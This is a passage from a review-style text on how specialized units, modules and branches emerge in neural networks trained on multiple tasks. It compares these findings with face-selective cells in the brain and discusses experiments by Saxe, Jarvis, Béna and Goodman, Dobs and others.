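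Recordings of single neurons in monkeys performing a similar task with colored, moving dots come closer to answering that. In one monkey, about 65 percent of the responsive neurons were selective for the relevant feature in one of the tasks, while neurons in the other mostly encoded one feature regardless of the task. (Flesch and colleagues later corrected their monkey figures, in which they had switched the color and motion labels.) The comparison with networks is also loose because the people learned mainly in blocks of one task at a time, while the networks learned from mixed examples.

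### The neural race

The two blob tasks conflict, since the same image can require different answers. When tasks require the same intermediate computation, small starting weights instead lead them to share units. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, explain this with gated deep linear networks, whose units compute weighted sums and whose gates switch whole groups of units or connections on and off for each example. The gates let the network compute nonlinear functions, but the equations for its weights remain as tractable as those for a linear network.

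Their main example has *M* groups of inputs and *M* groups of outputs, which makes *M*² routes. Each route is a task in which the network must apply the same mapping from one input group to one output group and ignore the rest. The network could use a separate set of hidden units for each route or the same hidden units for all of them. Both solutions can reach zero training error.

Shared pathways learn faster than dedicated ones because a weight receives an update from every example that passes through it. If *P* routes share a set of hidden units, and the weights are otherwise equally strong, the weights within the hidden layers learn at a rate proportional to *P*, and the weights into and out of those layers learn at a rate proportional to √*P*. With ten input groups and ten output groups, full sharing makes *P* = 100, so the hidden weights learn 100 times as fast as they would on a dedicated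 route, and the outer weights ten times as fast. Shared and dedicated pathways reduce the same error, in what Saxe and colleagues call a race. The shared pathways remove most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown, leaving little to drive the dedicated ones, which stay weak.

The advantage of sharing depends on how many routes the network trains on. In simulations, networks reliably developed shared representations once training covered about 40 percent of the routes, and they then also performed well on routes left out of training. A similar threshold appeared in tasks made by altering two standard sets of small images, with 1,600 tasks from one set and 10,000 from the other. Networks with large starting weights, however, learned every trained route but kept a different random representation for each input group, and they failed on new routes.

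The equations are exact only for gated linear networks with specially aligned starting weights and data whose correlations share a convenient structure, though simulations starting from small random weights followed them closely. A larger limitation is that the researchers chose the gates in advance. The gates determine which units are available to each task, so the theory shows which permitted solution is learned fastest but does not explain how an ordinary network would form its gates.

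### Why modules can fail to specialize

A designer can also divide a network into modules before training and hope that each one learns a different part of the problem. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) show why this often fails in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*. They gave linear networks three binary features for the size, shape and color of each of eight objects, and an identity code with a separate input for each object. The networks had to output some of the features and a unique label for each object.

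A module that used only the features could generalize well, because four randomly chosen objects determine its mapping 91 percent of the time, while a mapping that depends on identity requires all eight. But the identity code also predicts the features perfectly in the training data, and gradient descent uses both sources. According to the paper's equations, if the network receives three copies of the identity code at the same strength as the features, those copies supply 3/11 of each feature output. An object left out of training has no trained identity weights, so its output lacks the identity code's contribution.

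Jarvis and colleagues proved that a network with one shared hidden layer mixes the features with the identity code for every dataset in the family they studied. Giving the feature outputs and the labels separate hidden layers did not prevent the mixing, because the feature module still received the identity code. The module learned a purely feature-based mapping only when both its inputs and its outputs were limited to features.

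Jarvis and colleagues use a stricter standard for specialization than the ablation test. In the network with separate hidden layers for features and labels, the wiring guarantees that disabling the feature module would ruin the feature outputs and leave the label outputs intact. They would still say that the module had failed to specialize, because it relied partly on information that does not transfer to new objects.

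The proofs cover linear networks, but a test with an image network gave a consistent result. The network received images of three handwritten digits side by side and was trained to identify each digit separately as well as the whole number from 0 to 999. When both outputs shared all their layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with learning the digits. With two parallel sets of filters, each half the size, the digit output generalized well to new images.

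### Sharing in ReLU networks

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied how a network forms its own gates. They trained ReLU networks to list the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. They then found a gated linear network whose error closely matched the ReLU network's throughout training.

The matching network had four groups of units. One group was active in all three contexts and the other three were each active in two, so no units were specific to a single context. A simplified version shows how such groups can still produce an output specific to context A. In this version, group AB has activity 1 in contexts A and B and 0 in C, and groups AC and BC follow the same pattern.

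| Context | AB | AC | BC | Output: ½(AB + AC − BC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each group contributes to the wrong output in some context, and another group cancels the error. Ablating group AB changes the output to ½ in context A and −½ in context B but leaves it correct in context C, so its units matter in two contexts and not in the third. The researchers call this structured mixed selectivity. It differs from the random mixing in a lazy network because training has shaped the features and the sharing follows a regular pattern.

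Learning speed again explains the result. A group active in two contexts learns faster than a group active in one because it learns from more examples. When Jarvis and colleagues simulated a network with one group per context, its error fell more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's.

The proof that the four-group arrangement is the only match, and the fastest one available, applies to networks with one hidden layer trained on this dataset. Its last step compares the two remaining candidates by simulation. In further experiments with four and five contexts, one group was always active and each of the others was active in all contexts but one. With a second hidden layer, the first layer became fully shared and the second kept groups active in two of the three contexts. This result comes from simulations, which varied from run to run.

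This pattern may explain why Flesch and colleagues found so many task-specific units. With only two contexts, a unit active in all but one is active in just one, so the same rule would produce a group for each task and another group active in both. Nobody has shown that the rule extends to their task, which had different inputs and outputs. If it holds generally, experiments with two tasks overstate how specialized units become when a network learns many tasks.

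A network can learn more separate pathways than a task needs if that solution is faster to learn. In a smaller experiment, Jarvis and colleagues used four points in two classes. A straight line could not separate the classes using the first two inputs alone, but the third input separated them by a gap of 2Δ. One solution used the gap and had a pathway for each class, while another had a pathway for each point. The two-pathway solution was faster to learn when Δ was above about 0.82, and the four-pathway solution was faster below that. The ReLU network learned the faster solution in each case, so for small gaps it learned four pathways although two would have been enough.

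### How inputs and the number of tasks change the outcome

The form of the input can also decide whether units are shared or separate. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, trained networks with 200 ReLU hidden units to sort stimuli into two classes by rules that differed between two contexts. Three variables mattered for the decision and four were irrelevant. Each network learned between one and 20 such tasks at once, each with its own random rule in each context.

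At one extreme, each variable had its own direction in the input, making the input low-dimensional. At the other, each combination of values had its own direction. The researchers also tested mixtures of the two.

| Input | Few tasks per context | Many tasks per context |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per variable | Separate units for each context | Separate units for each context |
| One direction per combination | No organization by context | Separate subspaces, but not separate units |

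Because the input is low-dimensional, a linear readout cannot apply different rules in different contexts if the hidden units only pass on the variables. The network therefore has to split the stimuli into groups that a linear readout can handle. Splitting them by context always works. Splitting them by a decision variable, such as color, works for some tasks, but each added task rules out some of these alternatives to context. If every rule depends on one of three decision variables, Johnston and Fusi's formula for the expected number of workable alternatives is 3 × (2/3)^*P*, where *P* is the number of tasks. This is two for one task and about 0.05 for ten.

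When every combination has its own direction, a linear readout could solve the tasks directly from the input, so the network does not need to split the stimuli. With many tasks, the hidden activity instead takes on the structure of the required outputs, which differs between contexts.

Learning speed explained the boundary between these outcomes. Johnston and Fusi separated mixed inputs into their two components and trained networks on each alone. Context-specific units began to disappear at about the point where networks learned faster from the component with one direction per combination than from the other component. Adding irrelevant variables slowed learning from that component, and context-specific units then survived in more heavily mixed inputs.

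Except for the counting argument, these results come from simulations of networks with one hidden layer, and the outcomes also changed with the learning regime. The researchers measured specialization from activity, counting units that were nearly silent in every context but one. Zeroing a silent unit has no effect, so this measure is good evidence that such units are unnecessary in the other contexts, but it does not show how much they matter in their own. The threshold in their map of outcomes was also low, since a network counted as having separate units once more than 5 percent of its units met this criterion. Johnston and Fusi (2026) extend the conclusion about low-dimensional inputs from context-dependent tasks to complex behavior more generally in *When and why modular representations emerge*.

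### Interference between tasks

Sharing units means that training on one task can change performance on another, as it did for the words in Bullinaria's experiment. For a small step of gradient descent on task A, the change in task B's error is approximately

−η × ( *g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ )

where *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ are the two tasks' gradients, the lists of slopes that show how each task's error depends on each weight. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on A also helps B. If they point in opposing directions, training on A makes B worse. Tasks that use entirely separate units and weights have a product of zero, so neither helps nor harms the other.

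*Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off. Representations dedicated to particular combinations of task features protect tasks from interference but prevent generalization to overlapping tasks, while reusable components allow generalization but risk interference. Johnston and Fusi measured a related trade-off by teaching trained networks a third context. Networks with separate units learned the new context faster when it reused the rules of a familiar one. Networks without separate units could learn faster when the rules were new, although this result depended more on how many tasks they had already learned.

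Gradients from different tasks can also differ in size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) notes that conflicting or unequal gradients can cause a network to learn only some of the tasks in a mixture. In that case, weak performance on a task may mean the network has barely learned it, so an ablation test would have little to measure.

*KPFlow* (2025) extends the analysis of interference to recurrent networks, where a change in one weight affects activity at many later time steps. It compares the change in activity that a task's own errors would cause with the change that another task's errors would cause. The score runs from 1, when both push the activity in the same direction, to −1, when they push in opposite directions. In 20 networks that learned four tasks together, the scores grouped the tasks by whether they followed a "pro" or an "anti" rule. This grouping was present from the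 start of training and predicted which tasks would later share their internal dynamics.

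## Experiments with two connected modules: varying connections, size and correlation

Jarvis and colleagues showed that giving two outputs their own hidden layers does not guarantee that each layer learns a separate function. Béna and Goodman asked how few connections there must be between two parts of a network before the parts specialize. They built small networks from two modules and varied the number of connections between the modules, the modules' size and the correlation between the things the network had to recognize.

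### One trial of the parity task

Each network receives two handwritten digits and must output one of them. The correct answer is the first digit if one is odd and the other even, and the second digit if both are odd or both are even. The networks also learn the reverse rule as a second target, so that neither digit is the right answer more often overall.

Each module is a recurrent layer, with 25 units in the main experiment. All the units within a module connect to one another, but only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between the two modules are present.

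1. The first module receives the image of the 0 and the second receives the image of the 3. The images usually stay in place while the network runs for two to five time steps.
2. Each module can recognize its own digit and send the other module a single bit, for odd or even.
3. The digits differ in parity, so the answer is 0.
4. Each module has a readout that gives every possible digit a score, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score in either readout. The first module should therefore give 0 a high score, and the second should keep all its scores low.

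(The paper's own worked example gives 3 as the answer, which contradicts its equation, but the networks learn both rules, so the results do not depend on this.)

A complete division of labor can solve this task, because neither module needs any information about the other's digit beyond its parity. But training does not force the network to divide the work this way, and a module can receive enough information to identify both digits.

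### How many links each value of Q allows

The number Q measures structural modularity by comparing the share of connections inside modules with the share expected by chance. Each module of *n* units has *n*² internal connections, and *pn*² links run in each direction between modules. A share 1/(1 + *p*) of all connections is therefore internal. Random rewiring would put half of them inside modules, so

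Q = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

With two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5. For modules of 25 units, there are 625 possible links each way.

| *p* | Links each way | Share of connections inside modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 91% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.498 |

At *p* = 0.1, the network looks highly modular by this measure, yet Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization in networks with Q above 0.4. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. In the abstract of a 2023 preprint version, they wrote that modular wiring does not guarantee specialization "except at extreme levels".

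The number of links helps explain the result. The task requires one bit in each direction, but at *p* = 0.1 each unit sends an average of 2.5 links to the other module. Together these links can carry far more than parity, and training does not penalize the extra information. The rise looks sharp partly because of the scale, since every network with between one and 69 links each way has a Q between 0.4 and 0.5. The relationship is clearer on a logarithmic scale of *p*.

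A more serious complication is that specialization was strongest in networks whose modules barely worked together. Accuracy increased with the number of links, and Béna and Goodman report in the preprint's supplement that it was only about 60 percent when links were sparsest. A network that always reported the first digit, regardless of the rule, would also score 60 percent, because that digit is the answer half the time and the two digits are identical in another tenth of cases. One link each way should be enough to carry the parity bit, but the trained networks evidently did not use these links well.

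### Scoring specialization

Béna and Goodman scored specialization by probing, ablation and correlation. For each measure, they took a module's rescaled score for the first digit and subtracted its score for the second. This gives a difference *F*₁ for the first module and *F*₂ for the second, and the network's specialization is

*F* = |*F*₁ − *F*₂| / 2

Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 95 percent of the time and the other digit 50 percent of the time. After rescaling so that chance (10 percent) counts as 0, these scores are 0.94 and 0.44, and the difference is 0.50. If the other module has the same two scores with the digits swapped, its difference is −0.50 and the network scores 0.50. If both modules favored the same digit equally, the network would score 0.

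For the ablation measure, they froze the trained network and used a common readout to identify both digits from the two modules. They then silenced one module and recorded how much accuracy fell on each digit. This shows which module the readout relies on to identify each digit, whereas an ordinary ablation measures the damage to the network's answers on its original task. For the correlation measure, they held one digit fixed, varied the other and checked how similar a module's activity remained.

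All three measures showed the same trend as the number of connections between the modules decreased. The remaining experiments mainly use probing, so they are better evidence about where information is available than about which module is necessary for each digit.

### Correlated digits

Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were the same, to imitate the correlations in natural scenes, where horses often appear on green backgrounds and cars on gray ones. High covariance prevented specialization. Their explanation is that knowing one digit reveals a lot about the other. In the extreme case, the digits are always identical, so there is only one digit to recognize.

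Part of this effect could come from the measure. In a perfectly specialized network, each module carries only its own digit. With independent digits, a probe reads a module's own digit perfectly and the other at chance, so *F* is 1. If the digits match 80 percent of the time, a probe can get the other digit right 80 percent of the time by repeating the module's own. The rescaled scores are then 1 and 0.78, and *F* falls to 0.22 although the network has not changed. This assumes that the probe is trained and tested on correlated pairs. A measure that holds one digit fixed, like the one Dorrell and colleagues used, would avoid the problem.

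Dorrell and colleagues proved that correlated variables still favor separate units if their extreme values occur in every combination. Varying how often two digits match both changes their correlation and makes some combinations rarer, so this experiment does not show which change affects specialization.

The modules specialized more when they received letters from two separate groups instead of digits from the same set. Béna and Goodman suggest that learning to recognize one group then helps less with the other, and that recognizing both takes more capacity.

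### Inputs, outputs and module size

When each module received a different digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules, because a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, either had the input it needed to do the whole task. Specialization was then weaker overall and depended mainly on module size, appearing when the modules became too small for one of them to recognize both digits.

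A shortage of units promotes specialization here by preventing both modules from representing both digits. Large modules that each represent both digits score low even if the digits occupy different units within each module, because the measure compares only whole modules. A low score therefore shows that the division between modules does not match the division between digits, but it does not show that the digits share units.

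Specialization also depended on how the outputs were read. When each module had its own readout, the networks often relied on one module for most answers, especially when there were many connections between modules. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized. Béna and Goodman point out that one module making decisions while the other supplies context is also a kind of specialization, though their measures do not detect it. When both modules fed a common readout, specialization was higher throughout and did not require extremely sparse connections. The finding that only extremely sparse connections produce specialization therefore applies most directly to networks with separate readouts.

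A narrow layer of five units between the modules and the readout also increased specialization. Béna and Goodman suggest that this layer limits how much the readout can compute, leaving more of the computation to the modules.

The charts of these results use a logarithmic color scale that extends down to a specialization of 0.01, so a visible contrast can represent a small difference. Each chart also varies two factors and averages over the third, which hides any effect that depends on a particular combination of all three.

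### Changes within a trial

Béna and Goodman also measured specialization at each time step in networks with separate inputs and a common readout. Their score runs from 1 for complete specialization in the first digit to −1 for complete specialization in the second.

With unchanging images, the modules started out specialized. In densely linked networks, specialization dropped sharply as soon as the modules began to communicate, then fell no further. Béna and Goodman think this is because all the information is available at the start, so exchanges after the first add little. To test this, they mixed each image with newly chosen parts of other images at every step, so that each step brought new information about the digit. Specialization in densely linked networks then kept falling throughout the trial, especially when there was more noise.

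In a third version, the digits appeared at random times against a noisy background. Neither module was specialized until the first digit appeared, when its own module specialized in it and the other module began to represent it too. When the second digit appeared, each module shifted toward its own digit before specialization declined again. These shifts were faster in networks with more connections.

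A network's measured specialization therefore depends on the time step at which it is measured. Modules can look specialized at the first step and interchangeable by the last, even though the weights have not changed.

### What the design can establish

The task divides into two recognition problems linked by one bit of information, and the researchers designed the modules to match. This makes the negative result more convincing. If modules with a Q of 0.41 specialize only weakly on a task built to be divided, modular wiring alone is unlikely to produce strong specialization on tasks that are harder to divide. The match also makes the positive result less general, because scarce connections or units might not produce such a clear division when there is no obvious way to split the task. Béna and Goodman also raise the opposite possibility, that the setting may be too simple for some kinds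 of specialization to emerge.

Measuring only two predefined modules could also miss specialized groups of units that span both. Shi and colleagues found that sparsity can produce task-selective groups of weights without predefined modules. Béna and Goodman used small networks trained only by supervised gradient descent, and did not compare Q with other measures of structural modularity.

### Branches with no links between them

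Branched networks separate their modules further, with branches that process the same input in parallel and exchange no information until a final layer combines their outputs. Li and Deza (2021), in *What Matters In Branch Specialization?*, trained such networks on Gabor patches (blurred patches of stripes) and tested each branch by setting its output to zero.

In the first experiment, the network had to output the angle of the stripes and the average color of the image. One branch was convolutional (built from filters, which suit edges and angles), and the other was fully connected, which suits averaging. In all ten runs, the convolutional branch specialized in angle and the fully connected branch in color. Disabling either branch ruined performance on its own task and left performance on the other task intact, which is a double dissociation. The split persisted when one task counted for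 much more of the training error than the other.

Li and Deza then trained a network with two identical convolutional branches to report the angle and size of the pattern. The branches still specialized, though less completely. Finally, they alternated training between the two tasks at regular intervals, using a method that protects weights important to the earlier task. The table shows the average squared error on the angle task.

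| Training | Intact | Less important branch disabled | More important branch disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different branches, both tasks together | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Identical branches, both tasks together | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.338 |
| Switching tasks every epoch | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| Switching tasks every 10 epochs | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 0.340 |

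Switching every ten epochs (passes through the training images) spread the angle task over both branches, but it also made the intact network's error about 13 times as large as switching every epoch did. Slow switching may have reduced specialization directly, or it may have left the network with a poorly learned task.

These results seem to conflict with those of Béna and Goodman, who found that modules with shared inputs specialized only when they were small. Li and Deza's identical branches also shared their input, and each had about 266,000 weights, probably enough to learn both simple tasks. The results may differ because of how specialization was measured. If a branch contains information about the angle that the final layer does not use, a probe would find it, but disabling the branch would do no harm. The tasks also differ, and Li and Deza's branches could not communicate. No experiment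 has separated these explanations.

### Why identical branches divide the work

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, offer an explanation based on gradient descent. When a network adds up the outputs of its branches, the gradient for a weight in one branch is the product of two factors:

(error signal of the whole network) × (effect of the weight on its own branch's output)

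The first factor is the same for every branch. Once one branch has learned to handle an example, the network's error on it is close to zero. The example then no longer changes any branch, so the others stop learning to handle it. A small advantage in the random starting weights can therefore determine which branch learns to handle the example.

The same reasoning implies that some branches will do nothing. In a toy problem with four training examples, the number of active branches stayed almost constant as Brokman and Gilboa added more branches, and in one run only three of 20 were active. In a network with 16 branches that classified photographs, some branches also became inactive, while others specialized in certain classes or in certain views, such as close-ups of animals' heads.

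This explains why branches tend not to duplicate each other, but not why two tasks should go to different branches, since one branch could learn both. Duplication also does sometimes occur. Li and Deza noticed that networks with identical branches were more likely to use both branches when trained on a single task.

Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, suggest a feedback loop that would keep related features together. The early layers of a branch learn features that its later layers can use, and the later layers build on the features the early ones provide. In one layer of InceptionV1, a large image network with parallel branches, they found, for example, that all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 units. The odds of this happening by chance are below one in 10²⁰. That branch also used larger filters than its neighbors, which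 might favor curves, but the matching branch in the previous layer had filters of the same size and specialized in color.

The division may not depend on the branches, which may only make it easier to see. In networks whose early layers had no branches, Voss and colleagues found that the strongest pattern in the connections still separated color features from black-and-white ones. This evidence concerns what units respond to and how they connect, and no ablation tested whether the branches were necessary for different tasks.

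*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) examines later layers, where many units respond to several unrelated things. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into simpler features. Many animal features depended heavily on one branch, but that branch typically supplied only about 40 to 60 percent of their strength, so they also depended on units elsewhere in the layer.

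### Other ways to separate modules

Training can also reward separation directly. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained to minimize the information shared by two groups of units.

One network had to produce two chaotic signals, and most units in each group came to track only one of them. But in some runs, the groups divided the signals' components differently. The evidence is correlational, since it shows which output each unit tracked but not what would happen if the unit were disabled.

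*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) compared wiring with competition in image networks. The main layers of these networks had 512 units each, while Béna and Goodman's main networks had 50 units in total.

One set of networks was trained with a penalty that concentrated weights within predefined groups. This lowered accuracy, and the groups did not develop meaningful roles, which agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that modular wiring is not enough to produce specialization. In another set, only the group that responded most strongly to an image stayed active. Training rewarded these networks for clearly favoring one group for each image and for using the groups evenly across images, but gave them no information about which images belonged together. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, went to the same group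 about three times as often as expected by chance, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

The training objective encourages the network to use different groups for different images, so it guaranteed some division, but not the match with meaningful categories. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same objective but kept every group active. Those groups became associated with particular classes too, but they relied on one another and could not work well alone.

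## Experiments with image networks trained on faces and objects

Dobs and colleagues trained one set of layers to recognize both faces and objects, then tested whether the network used separate groups of units for the two tasks. Unlike Rossigneux and Haroun, they did not reward the network for this separation, and the network had no separate modules or branches for the tasks.

### One network for two tasks

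In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019) trained nine copies of VGG16, a standard image network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. One copy learned to recognize 1,000 people and another learned 600 categories of object, each from 300,000 photographs. The other seven learned both tasks. Each of these used the same early layers for both tasks, then split into a face branch and an object branch at a different depth from the others.

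Sharing layers between the two tasks reduced accuracy only slightly. The separate networks identified the right person 94.60 percent of the time and the right object 57.22 percent of the time, compared with 93.99 and 55.37 percent for a network that shared everything up to its last layer. Only the networks with the three latest splits did significantly worse than the separate ones. Their small drops in accuracy do not necessarily mean that the tasks interfered, because one network had to fit both tasks into the capacity that each separate network used for one.

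The researchers thought that faces and objects might need much the same features, or that the shared network might have divided internally even though it had no branches. Accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

In the first part of the 2022 experiment, Dobs and colleagues again trained separate VGG16 networks for faces and objects, then tested how well a simple classifier could recognize new faces and objects from each network's activity.

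| Network trained on | Faces decoded correctly | Objects decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 82.2% | 17.3% |
| Objects | 29.3% | 74.1% |

Each network was poor at the other's task, so training on one task does not produce the features that the other needs. This makes a common pool of features less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a network trained on both tasks could learn features that neither task would produce alone. As in the earlier experiment, a single network trained on both tasks did nearly as well on each as the separate networks did. The researchers then disabled parts of it.

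### Ranking and disabling the filters

The researchers first ranked the filters in each convolutional layer by their importance for each task, using a greedy procedure. For faces, they disabled the filter whose removal raised the error most, then, with that filter still disabled, the one whose removal raised it most further, and so on. They ranked the filters for objects in the same way. Testing each filter with all the others intact would be simpler, but it would underrate filters that have near-duplicates. In a greedy ranking, such a filter can rise once its near-duplicate has been disabled.

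They then disabled the top 20 percent of filters for faces, measured the damage to both tasks, and repeated this with the top 20 percent for objects. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, so each ablation there removes about 102. If the two rankings were unrelated, the two sets would share about 20 filters by chance.

The segregation index is the ablation index described earlier. It first passed 1/3 at the sixth convolutional layer and reached 0.75 at the thirteenth. At 1/3, an ablation does twice as much damage to its own task as to the other, and at 0.75 it does seven times as much. The network had therefore largely separated the two tasks before its fully connected layers. This supports the second explanation for the 2019 result, that forcing the tasks to share layers does little harm if the network can divide those layers itself.

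The low index in the early layers is harder to interpret. It may reflect sharing, since edges and colors are useful for recognizing almost anything, and a filter that both tasks use receives updates from both, which should favor sharing for the reason Saxe and colleagues gave. But later layers also depend on the early layers' output. If removing a fifth of the early filters ruined both tasks, performance on each would drop by a similar amount and the index would be near zero, even if some of those filters mattered more for one task.

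### What the controls exclude

Because the researchers chose each group of filters by how much removing it harmed one task, the method might find segregation in any network. To test this, they trained a network on two tasks made by mixing faces and objects at random. The index was 0.01, so neither the ranking procedure nor training on two tasks is enough alone to produce segregation.

In another control, both tasks were of the same kind but used different sets of images, and this produced only slight segregation. Differences between image sets can therefore contribute to segregation, but a difference of the size tested cannot account for an index of 0.75.

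The researchers also replaced faces with other categories, including food and cars, and found varying degrees of segregation. A network can thus develop separate filters for a category, such as cars, that has no known brain region of its own. Faces may not need a special explanation, since a network that must make many fine distinctions within one category may develop filters for it, whatever the category. The network and the brain might differ on cars because few people spend their childhood learning to distinguish hundreds of them.

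These controls don't separate the effects of what the tasks require from the effects of what the pictures show. Each picture belongs to either the face task or the object task, never both, and the tasks share no labels. The pictures also come from separate collections. In the 2019 experiment, the faces came from VGGFace2, a database of people, and the objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A filter that responded to the typical framing of a portrait could matter more for the face task without representing anything about the face.

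With the random mixtures, the index measures separation only between the two mixed tasks. Suppose a network had one set of filters for faces and another for objects, with no filter serving both. If each task were half faces and half objects, disabling the face filters would hurt both tasks equally. The index would be zero even though the network processed faces and objects separately. An index of 0.01 therefore shows that the filters did not divide between the two mixed tasks, but they may still have divided between faces and objects. Ranking the same network's filters once for all the faces and once for all the objects would test this directly.

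### Dissociable units without separate tasks

Another way to test whether images alone are enough to produce specialization is to train a network without giving it separate tasks. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, trained AlexNet, an older and smaller image network, on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet without labels, so the training objective did not specify faces or any other category. The network received altered versions of each photograph, such as crops, and learned to give versions of the same photograph similar outputs while keeping different photographs apart. This is called self-supervised learning because the training signal comes from the images themselves.

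The researchers then used a procedure from brain-scanning studies. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects and picked out the units that responded significantly more to one category than to the others. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7 percent of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. These units kept their preferences on a second, quite different set of pictures. An untrained network had fewer selective units (14.6 percent in the same layer), and their preferences were weaker and did not carry over to the second set.

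For the ablation test, the researchers froze the network and trained a separate readout to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the labels could not have shaped the network's units. The correct category was among the readout's top five predictions 61.5 percent of the time. The researchers then silenced all the face-selective units in the network and recorded the change in accuracy for every category. They repeated this for each of the other three groups of units.

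Silencing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten categories it affected most. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. The other groups showed similar contrasts. Across all 1,000 categories, the patterns of damage from different groups were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on average). Silencing random groups with the same number of units in each layer produced no meaningful differences between categories.

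Picking the ten worst-affected categories gives large numbers, but Prince and colleagues chose the categories on one set of images and measured the damage on another. Their choice of units was also more independent of the damage than in the VGG16 experiment, because they selected units by response, whereas the greedy ranking selected filters by the damage itself. The two experiments' numbers can't be compared directly, because the VGG16 experiment reports a ratio for each layer, while Prince and colleagues report drops in accuracy after silencing units in every layer at once.

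The ablation did not test face recognition, however, because ImageNet has no categories for faces or individual people. Silencing the face units reduced accuracy most for dog breeds and things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Silencing the word units impaired the recognition of insects, padlocks and wallets. These results suggest that each group handles a broad family of visual features that includes those of faces or words. In general, the more a category activated a group of units before the ablation, the more its accuracy fell afterward (the correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57).

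Training on varied images with an objective that distinguishes between them can therefore be enough to produce groups of units with separable functions, even without a division into tasks. Results from networks with parallel streams suggest something similar. Tamura (2023), in *Spontaneous segregation of visual information between parallel streams*, found that color and shape information separated between streams without instruction. Bakhtiari (2022), in *Modeling specialized pathways of mammalian visual system with Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that one of two parallel pathways came to specialize in what an object is and the other in where it is.

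The task split may still have had an effect in VGG16. The object network was trained on many varied photographs, yet a classifier could identify only 29.3 percent of faces from its activity. Images may be enough to set face-related units apart, while telling one person from another requires features that develop only when the training task depends on them.

### Whether face units are about faces

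If general visual experience produces face units, those units should respond systematically to non-face objects, as biological face cells do. Face cells are neurons that respond more to faces than to anything else, and in monkeys they are found in the inferotemporal cortex, the region that recognizes objects. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) showed monkeys hundreds of objects and found that a cell's responses to the non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Color and simple shape did not explain this relationship. Information in networks trained on general objects explained it, but information in networks trained to classify faces did not. They conclude that each cell is tuned to a direction in a general space of objects, and that faces lie far along that direction.

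*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reaches a compatible conclusion from pictures of objects that happen to look like faces. The cells' preference for these pictures came mostly from the parts that looked like eyes. A part such as an egg yolk does not look much like an eye on its own, so the cells evidently do not need a real facial feature to respond.

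Prince and colleagues found similar evidence in human brain scans. Predictions from the face units of their self-supervised network had a correlation of 0.58 with recorded responses in a face-selective region. The correlation was only 0.32 for a network trained solely to recognize people, although it did so very well. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* proposes that the brain's face and scene regions are parts of one such common space, and that selectivity for faces or scenes arises where those images happen to fall in it.

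A common space also allows units to fall between categories. *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity for Faces* (van Dyck and Dobs, 2025) examined an AlexNet trained only to recognize objects. Up to about 12 percent of the units in a layer preferred faces to everything else, and up to about 2 percent preferred bodies. A similar share responded more to both faces and bodies than to any other category. The units' responses to new pictures formed a continuum from face to body rather than three distinct types.

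The mixed units also carried information about both faces and bodies. In some of the middle layers, a classifier identified people better from mixed units than from body units, and body parts better from mixed units than from face units. Van Dyck and Dobs did not disable any mixed units to test whether the network relies on this information, and they say the units' precise role remains unclear. If such units do matter for both faces and bodies, an experiment that compared only faces with scenes would miss the overlap.

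In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against a purely general code. They recorded from face cells in three monkeys while the animals looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects. For each cell, they found the direction in object space along which its response increased, once using only objects and once using only faces. If the cell uses one general code, the two directions should agree.

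The cells' directions for faces and objects agreed at first. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the direction for faces diverged, and in 62 percent of the cells in one face region it clearly reversed along the main dimensions of object space. The cells then became sensitive to finer differences between faces, and the researchers could reconstruct a face's identity better from the later responses. Objects caused no such switch. Units in an object-trained AlexNet showed no comparable mismatch between the two directions, as expected, since each unit has only one direction.

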